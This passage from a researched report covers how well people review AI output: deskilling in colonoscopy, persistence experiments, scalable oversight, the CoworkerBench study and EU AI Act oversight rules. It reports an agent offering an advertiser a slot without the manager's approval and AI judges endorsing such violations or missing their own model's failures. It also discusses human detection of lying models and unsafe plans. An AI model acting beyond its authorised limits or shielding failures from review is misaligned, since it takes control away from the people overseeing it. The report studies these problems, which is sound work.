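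Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. But the suspension creates a different problem, because patients from a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could only partly check this, since the records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

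With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the AI was also helping in Poland, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were searching less well even when they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the doctors' behaviour as an explanation. They add that the same effect may have exaggerated AI's benefit in the randomised trials by lowering detection rates among doctors working without it.

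It would also be surprising if doctors lost in three months a skill they had practised for 28 years. Osmani suggests that they may just have changed their habits. A doctor used to the AI marking growths may look less carefully when it is off, but she could start looking carefully again whenever she chose. The Polish study therefore shows, at most, that unaided performance fell, which could be due to lost skill or reduced effort.

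*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
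|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations after the AI was removed, which raised the group's average. The AI helped these doctors while they had it, but they don't seem to have learned anything lasting from it.

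Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that disappears once doctors stop using AI would fit both results, and would look more like reduced effort than lost skill.

Other explanations could reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline, since its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a true fall of about five points. It also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

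A third study suggests that doctors' unaided detection may not always fall while they are using AI for other patients. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years as they did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors get better at colonoscopy over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI.

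Together, these studies give only weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill. Sánchez describes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, and Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating.

### Giving up sooner

If people do worse on fractions straight after a short session with an AI, they are probably trying less hard, since ten minutes is too little time to forget how to add fractions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. Two used fraction problems, and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance test.

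Liu and colleagues randomly gave some participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of a session lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. In the fraction experiments, the AI already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one. Everyone then did the last three problems without the AI. Participants could skip any problem.

The table shows how they did on those last three problems. The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

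| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The analysis omitted 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in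 correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

Giving up can explain only about half of the remaining gap in correct answers, because in each experiment the difference in skipping is about half as large as that gap. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the rest must come from problems they tried and got wrong. They may have tried less hard at those too.

But the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Some of the gap may therefore come from practice that the AI users missed, which would be a small example of people not acquiring a skill. The reading experiment is better evidence of reduced effort, because five reading questions are unlikely to teach anyone much.

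As with the developers, what people ask the AI for seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had it (77%). The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

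Participants had little reason to persist, since they earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately and acknowledge that the effect might not last for hours or days.

### How much of this applies to reviewing drafts

None of these researchers had experts edit drafts for months and then work from the sources alone. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* comes closest. In that study, five radiologists approved more drafts and read faster as they worked through seven batches. Those figures come from work with the drafts on screen, so they can't show whether the radiologists became worse at reading X-rays without drafts.

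The programming trial applies most clearly to newcomers. A trainee who starts her career correcting AI summaries sees competent summaries before she has made mistakes writing her own, much as the developers saw working code before they had written code that failed. The trial may understate her problem because its AI was a chatbot that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less from systems that do the whole task with little human involvement.

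But unlike the developers, the trainee has to look for mistakes in the draft. If she goes back to the transcript and works out why a sentence is wrong, she is practising something close to debugging. How much she learns will depend on how many errors she notices, and a trainee is likely to notice few.

The colonoscopy results are relevant to experienced reviewers because a doctor looking for growths that the AI didn't mark has a similar task to a reviewer looking for omissions. But even with AI, the doctor still has to steer the camera through the whole bowel and so keeps practising most of the job, while a reviewer can approve a draft without opening the source. Over a year, the reviewer could get far less practice than the Norwegian doctors did, so their results may be too reassuring for her.

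Reduced effort would matter most when a reviewer suddenly has to work without AI drafts. This happens when the system breaks down, or when a draft is so poor that she should discard it and start from the source, perhaps after approving 20 good ones in a row. If she behaves like Liu and colleagues' participants, she will be more inclined to patch the bad draft than to start again. Professional pride and fear of blame, which were absent from the experiments, could counteract this.

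Skill is also different from memory. In the water experiment, people who had a chatbot from the start remembered less about the documents, but forgetting one case file doesn't make anyone worse at reading the next. An official could remember little about the cases she approved this year and still be excellent at reading transcripts, or remember this week's cases well while her reading slowly gets worse.

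### Whether checking is a separate skill

Some experts think concern about lost skills is misplaced because AI changes which skills people need. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other things. A doctor whose AI spots polyps might spend more time making sure she has seen every fold of the bowel, or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot. They argue that hospitals need doctors who are competent both with and without AI, and should measure each competence separately and schedule some practice with the AI switched off.

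One of the Polish results fits this idea. The doctors found adenomas in fewer patients, but the average number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Perhaps they were mainly missing less important growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the comparison to be very informative. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, which would be surprising if they were using the time to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

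A survey of programmers offers some evidence that people can get better at judging AI work by doing it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 12% described new kinds of work, centred on building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI and writing down their unspoken standards so that the AI could follow them. Stating what makes work good may well sharpen a reviewer's judgement. However, the survey didn't measure whether these developers caught more errors than before, and people's impressions of their own learning are often wrong.

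In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries. Among newer competitors who reached the ICPC, a university contest that bans AI, those whose records had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. So practising heavily with AI may be compatible with great skill.

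Yao's explanation is that the contest's qualifying rounds filter people. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to learn more from each problem and the other uses it to avoid the problem, but only the first is likely to qualify. The results therefore mostly describe people for whom AI worked well. The signs of AI use are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is improving without AI will solve more problems at the first attempt too.

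Training in how AI goes wrong doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The trial doesn't show that such training is useless, because physicians without it might have done worse.

A likely reason is that checking a draft takes two abilities. The reviewer has to know when to be suspicious, which includes knowing that AI drafts tend to omit things and that fluent prose is no sign of accuracy. A short course could teach her that. She also has to recognise the right answer when she sees the source. A doctor who distrusts every AI-drafted reply will still send the wrong advice about a vomiting child if she doesn't know the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. That knowledge comes from medical training and practice, and the programming trial suggests that people gain less of this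 kind of knowledge when an AI does the work they would have learned from.

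## People judging AI answers with help from another AI

Even a reviewer who has kept all her skill may be unable to check an AI answer alone, because it is too long, too technical or outside her field. AI companies have this problem when they train their systems. They ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, the training rewards convincing answers even when they are wrong.

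*Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Most proposals give the person help from an AI. One model might criticise another's answer, two models might argue opposite sides, or a model might split a hard question into parts a person can judge. The person then has to assess two machine-written texts, the answer and the help. If a critique leaves out the worst flaw in an answer, the person has the same difficulty as an official whose interview summary leaves out an arrest.

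### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared several kinds of help for people judging AI answers. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot and asked people recruited through Prolific whether each sentence was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the right answers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed.

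The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI got only 60.5% right, while the majority answer of several people was right on 71.3%. A human check is most useful on these sentences, so Jain and colleagues used them to test nine kinds of help. A separate group of about 70 people received each kind, and another group had no help.

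| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate derived from the rest of its row and the AI's own accuracy. Jain and colleagues confirm that people with AI help did significantly worse than those without it on the sentences the AI got wrong (p < 0.001).

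Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Adding its confidence score gave a similar result. People were correct 84% of the time when the AI was right, but their accuracy fell significantly when it was wrong. They also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence. People over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading, and a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce the over-reliance in a follow-up experiment.

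Only the search results with quotations helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so people read parts of the source and drew their own conclusions. The barristers' proposal to index asylum transcripts instead of summarising them would work similarly. An AI still selects the quotations and can leave out the passage that matters, but there was no sign that this lowered accuracy here.

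Two other kinds of help made little difference. One was the search results without selected quotations, and the other was a "debate", in which people saw one complete AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. People may have ignored both kinds of help, since the debate in particular was twice as long as any other kind.

In a later round with the same pool of participants, who were now more experienced, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. People without help scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%, while seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Following the AI could now hurt people's accuracy more because they had become good at checking facts themselves, much as reading a summary instead of the passage hurt the stronger readers most.

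### Other tasks, including the detection of unsafe AI behaviour

Fact-checking single sentences is an unusually well-defined task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to 1,886 questions on general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

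The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly and the people 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so they could add little. Keeping the AI's answer when its confidence was high and using the human answer otherwise raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed correcting.

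On the questions where the AI was least confident, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into smaller ones and pass the difficult parts to a person. This worked well for questions about long documents but failed on all three tests of deception, apparently because the AI broke the topic of the conversation into questions instead of asking whether the speaker was being deceptive. If a chatbot misleads someone while giving gardening advice, the person reviewing the conversation could answer several sensible questions about soil and never consider whether the chatbot was lying, which is what they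 were there to judge.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on tasks closer to overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors at institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

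Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could change those answers. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the questions each model got right on its own and the ones it got wrong. The "AI right" column is calculated from the other published figures.

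| | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's partial answers | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's total accuracy, but people who saw them corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Sonnet got about 1,370 of the questions wrong. People working alone answered about 500 of those correctly, compared with about 280 for people who saw the suggestions. Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. In one set of questions, people working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, and people with Sonnet's suggestions missed 18.8%.

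Shi and colleagues tried to keep people from simply following the AI's first choice by putting the possible answers in random order and hiding the AI's ranking and confidence. But when the AI's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. Choosing at random among three answers would have been right about a third of the time. The AI may have given better reasons for its first choice, or the questions may have misled people and the AI in the same way.

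With Gemini's help, many people ended up editing a draft. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank for the person to answer.

The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the decline, because the researchers describe it as observational and the groups may have differed in other ways. The AI assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models they were compared with could on two sets of questions. This may have made some of the help unusually poor. On one of those sets, people with Sonnet's suggestions scored 26.3 points lower than people alone. But on questions about bias and fairness, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

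People working alone still had something valuable to offer, because their mistakes overlapped less with a model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.60). If someone could always tell whether to trust the human answer or Sonnet's, accuracy would reach 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Nobody has found a reliable way to do this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, model and confidence measure, and even the best rule for each one scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources on average.

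### Seeing the evidence and missing the error

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Participants checked long answers written by an early version of GPT-4. Half also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage.

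Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. The official who found "March" on page 3 of the transcript and looked no further could have been showing this bias. A search that turns up no problem is weak evidence that the answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. But research is useful as a check only if it raises confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones.

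This result seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, where quotations helped. One possible reason is that people in those experiments judged a single sentence and didn't see the AI fact-checker's verdict. Recchia and colleagues' participants began with a complete answer, which could influence what they looked for and how they interpreted it.

An earlier experiment in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' 2025 preprint tested a possible remedy. The researchers asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. They were more accurate than the others when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

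Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The participants may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. On factual questions, those who had more than one exchange with it were less likely to be right, although they may have talked longer about the harder questions. People who defer to an AI on everything they don't already know can outperform it without learning to recognise a bad argument, as long as they know some answers that it gets wrong, so their advantage shrinks as AI systems get more answers right.

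Who people believe made a judgement also affects how they review it, even when they have the source and the training to assess it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately incorrect grade. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either another teacher or an AI system had assigned the grade. Teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates in both groups, but they were significantly less likely to correct overly harsh grades if they thought an AI had assigned them.

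The two groups saw the same work and the same grades, so the AI label must have caused the difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. An employer might well choose these people to supervise an AI system.

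Programmers can miss an error even when their own test reveals it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

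Some people ran only general checks, others never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others produced that evidence but misread it. Suppose an agent writes a function to average a list of numbers but leaves out the last one. A programmer who runs it on 2, 4 and 9 gets 3 instead of 5. The error is on her screen, but she may miss it if she only wanted to know whether the program runs.

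Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded where people looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded, because a person can be busy without checking anything important. In preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, some described approving an agent's actions or repeatedly telling it to fix a problem without considering how it was doing the work. Several realised only after something went wrong that they had stopped paying attention.

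### When the AI does the work better

AI systems now do much better than people on some work, so a reviewer's own reading is not always the best standard. A reviewer who departs from the AI's answer on such work may be introducing a mistake.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with professionals in the same simulated office jobs. Both spent a working day handling email, chat and calendars among colleagues played by AI. Each task had a list of specific things the worker had to do or avoid. The table gives the results for eight tasks that 21 people did, half of them with an AI assistant.

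| | Requirements met | Workdays with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with an AI assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Best AI agent alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The best agent was OpenAI's Astra 6.2. The assistant was the earlier Astra 6, which met 70.0% of the requirements working alone at its highest setting. People did far better with the assistant than without it, but they still met fewer requirements than either model alone. However, they met every requirement on more workdays than Astra 6 alone, which did so on only 8.6% of workdays.

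The comparison put the people at a disadvantage. They were new to the company and worked on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, whereas an agent's turn took the same simulated time no matter how much the agent read. Of the 286 missed requirements that people explained, they said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 in their own jobs. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as a minimum.

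The gap also varied with the kind of work. On a larger set of 27 tasks, the average agent led people by 26 percentage points on technical requirements and by 21 points on most requirements that depended on other people. On discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's secret, its lead was one point, not statistically different from zero. Most of the people in the comparison also had an AI assistant. A manager might reasonably rely more on an agent's figures than on its judgement about what to tell a customer.

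Doing a job is not the same as checking it, and someone who would do the job worse may still spot a flaw in the result. But the results from Shi and colleagues show what can happen if the person has the last word. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people respond to it as they did to Sonnet:

| | Right answers kept (of 90) | Wrong answers corrected (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
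| Accept every AI answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Person decides alone | 69 | 4 | 72 |
| Person decides with AI help | 75 | 2 | 77 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. Help from the AI makes the person more accurate overall, but she corrects only about half as many of its mistakes as she does alone. When she works alone, though, she also gets about 21 questions wrong that the AI had right. It would be better to treat her disagreement as a reason to look again than to automatically replace the AI's answer with hers. These figures are only an illustration, and the real ones would depend on the AI and the task.

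Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 with similar results. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination usually beat both when the person was better.

Having another AI do the checking would not solve the problem, because AI judges also miss errors in the records they read. Barres and colleagues had five models read records of 446 workdays and judge whether the agent had handled each one well, without seeing the list of requirements. Four of the five caught only 22% to 38% of the failures. The fifth, Astra 6.2, caught 69%, but its detection rate was 33 points lower for failures by its own model, after adjusting for how hard those failures were for the other judges to catch.

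In one task, an agent working for a television station offered an advertiser a new time slot before the sales manager had approved it. All five AI judges repeatedly approved the workdays when this happened, and many of their explanations mentioned the offer and called it acceptable. Across all the cases where the judges didn't flag a violation of a requirement that reviewers considered fair, 39% of the explanations described the forbidden act and endorsed it, and another 47% didn't mention it.

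An AI judge did much better when it was given the requirements. Human reviewers who hadn't seen its decisions agreed with it on 82% of workdays, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 74%. People had already decided what each task required and checked that the requirements were fair, so the AI didn't have to work out whether an unapproved offer mattered. They had put much of their expertise into the checklist beforehand, as with the forms for extracting data from medical studies.

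## Procedures and laws that expect a reviewer to know the source

The law will require some organisations to have a person oversee their AI, whether or not she catches many errors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in asylum, hiring and medical devices. Article 14 sets out what the overseer must be able to do, but it doesn't specify how she should learn the facts of a case.

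### What Article 14 requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
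- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system.

An official who checks interview summaries could meet all five requirements without opening a transcript. She knows that the tool tends to leave things out, she has had training on automation bias, and she can reject any summary. But she won't know that the claimant gave a different date on page 31 of the transcript unless she reads that page.

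A strict regulator might reply that oversight can't be effective if the overseer lacks the facts. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the risk, which could justify more reading in an asylum case than in a minor dispute. But both points depend on how regulators and courts interpret the article.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a check on the facts in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under the law.

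None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An EU asylum office that introduced a high-risk tool today could use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied. Under the amendments, employers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

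Some drafting tools may fall outside Article 14 because the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk and do only a limited job, such as preparing material for a person to assess. A company could argue that this covers tools that summarize interviews. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address such cases and, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, interpret the exemptions narrowly. A system also loses the exemption if it is part of a larger one whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone. The exemption seems a poor fit for tools that summarize a claimant's statements for an official, because a summary can influence a decision without recommending anything.

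Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of oversight. *JOLT Digest*, a Harvard law publication, argues that laws like the AI Act require a human to be present without ensuring that the person is able to oversee the system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An inspector could use a checklist to see whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting AI too much. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how often the overseers detect faulty output and override it correctly.

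An office could easily pass the checklist but fail the test. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) therefore calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. A commentary in Tech Policy Press adds that tests should cover people working under time pressure and people who have used the system for a long time. If the only errors in a test are false statements, an official can do well by searching the transcript for each sentence in the summary, without showing that she would notice an omission.

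### What researchers have measured

Employers can do more than Article 14 requires. The table lists seven procedures that might help reviewers, with what the available experiments measured.

| Procedure | What researchers measured | Error detection or understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source before the draft | Accuracy of mammogram ratings; recall of documents when a chatbot came late | Both, in separate experiments |
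| Questions before approval | Feedback on faulty AI plans and drafts | Error detection |
| Links from claims to the source | Accuracy of fact-checking with quotations | Error detection |
| AI as a second reader | Findings missing from radiologists' reports | Error detection |
| Planted errors | Share of known errors that reviewers correct | Error detection |
| Personal accountability | Acceptance of faulty output; self-reported complacency | Error detection |
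| Regular work without AI | Unaided colonoscopy after a period with AI | Unaided skill |

Only the experiment with late chatbot access tested what people remembered when they couldn't look at the source. The other studies could favor a procedure that helps reviewers catch more errors but not understand the case any better.

### Reading the source first

Before opening the draft in a source-first review, the official could record a provisional decision and list the facts that any fair summary should include. If the draft leaves out a second arrest, her list can help her notice the omission. Her employer can later compare her provisional and final decisions to see how often the draft changed her mind.

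The evidence for this procedure is mixed. In the water experiment, people who had enough time and worked alone before getting a chatbot wrote more balanced essays and remembered almost as much as people who never had it. But breast radiologists in Milan who judged an image before seeing an AI's rating still abandoned a correct rating for a wrong one about a third of the time. Recording a judgement does little good if people readily give it up, so an employer could require reviewers to cite a passage in the source whenever they change their minds, though someone would need to test whether that helps.

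The main drawback is the time it takes. In the Home Office pilot, officials without the tool took 72 minutes per transcript. An official who always reads first spends roughly that long, then more time comparing her notes with the summary. The AI could still save her some writing and re-reading.

### Questions before approval

Some systems make people answer a question before they can accept an AI's output. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, and medicine and aviation used it before AI tools did, for example in checklists. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that these functions reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its suggestions did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that people found the most effective versions frustrating.

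Ghosh and colleagues tested such questions on AI plans, the lists of steps that some systems show along with a draft. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with source material, a plan and a draft based on that plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions their group was given, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

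One group chose a step in the plan and identified the assumption behind it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who considered assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. No other difference in over-reliance between any two groups was statistically significant, so these comparisons don't establish that either kind of question is better than none.

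A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the first. People who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people given no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The analysis also reverses the ranking of all four groups and rates tasks with faulty plans as easier to judge than tasks with sound ones. It may have swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers. If so, it would be good evidence for asking about assumptions, but the published results don't show whether the labels were swapped.

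The questions took little mental effort, since reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though people who answered them did worst. An employer who chose questions by asking staff which they liked might pick the less effective kind.

The question an official is asked probably affects her understanding too. She could answer one about the AI's assumptions from the draft alone, but if asked for the passage in the transcript that most weakens the summary, she would have to go back to it.

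### Links from the draft to the source

Another option is to link each sentence in the draft to the passage it came from. An official can then check "he left in March" by clicking the link instead of searching 40 pages, which makes false statements quicker to find. This approach fits the finding that people were better at judging AI answers when they saw evidence without a verdict.

Links help only if people follow them, and those who received web links with a chatbot's answer had little motivation to do so. Links can also mislead a careful reviewer. Suppose a 20-sentence summary cites passages on six of the transcript's 40 pages. An official who follows every link will have checked every sentence without seeing the other 34 pages, and may feel that she knows the interview well. A tool could reduce this problem by also marking the cited passages in the transcript, so that the official knows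 which pages she still has to read.

Developers have to build these links and make sure they lead to the right passages, extra work that the Home Office avoided in its pilot.

### AI as a second reader

A person can also do the work and have the AI check it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. After a radiologist finished her report, a commercial AI system compared it with the image and flagged anything she seemed to have missed. An outside radiologist then decided which flags mattered.

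The outside radiologist confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of the X-rays, or about 25. Most were lung nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations.

When the AI is the second reader, the radiologist searches the image and writes her own report before she sees the AI's output, so the AI can't draw her attention away from a cancer it has missed. She also keeps practising the whole task. A poor AI wastes time on false alarms and catches few of the cancers she missed, but it doesn't make her first reading worse. This assumes she searches as carefully when she knows an AI will check her work, which may not stay true for long.

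The procedure saves no time on the first report and adds work afterwards. In the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, Laurens Topff writes that the system flagged a considerable number of discrepancies, which a radiologist had to review. The 0.1% is also a minimum, because it leaves out anything that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The researchers' affiliations include Oxipit, which develops AI for radiology.

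An asylum office could use a similar procedure for text. The official would write her own summary, and the AI would then list passages in the transcript that seemed important but that she had left out. This would help her catch omissions, which people are bad at noticing, and she would judge each passage with the whole interview fresh in her mind. However, she would have to spend the time she now saves by not writing the summary.

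### Holding reviewers accountable

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments, with 1,370 people, on whether people check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In the first, participants played marketing staff who had to approve or reject four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. One post wrongly claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free delivery on every order when the offer applied only to orders over $50. Some participants had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others had to do only a basic check, with no manager reviewing the posts.

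People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to approve the faulty posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving the post with false opening hours. Complacency was not significantly related to approving the two correct posts. Le and Kunz found similar results among 160 retail workers who checked an AI report on customer reviews. The report falsely claimed that customers liked the range of colours.

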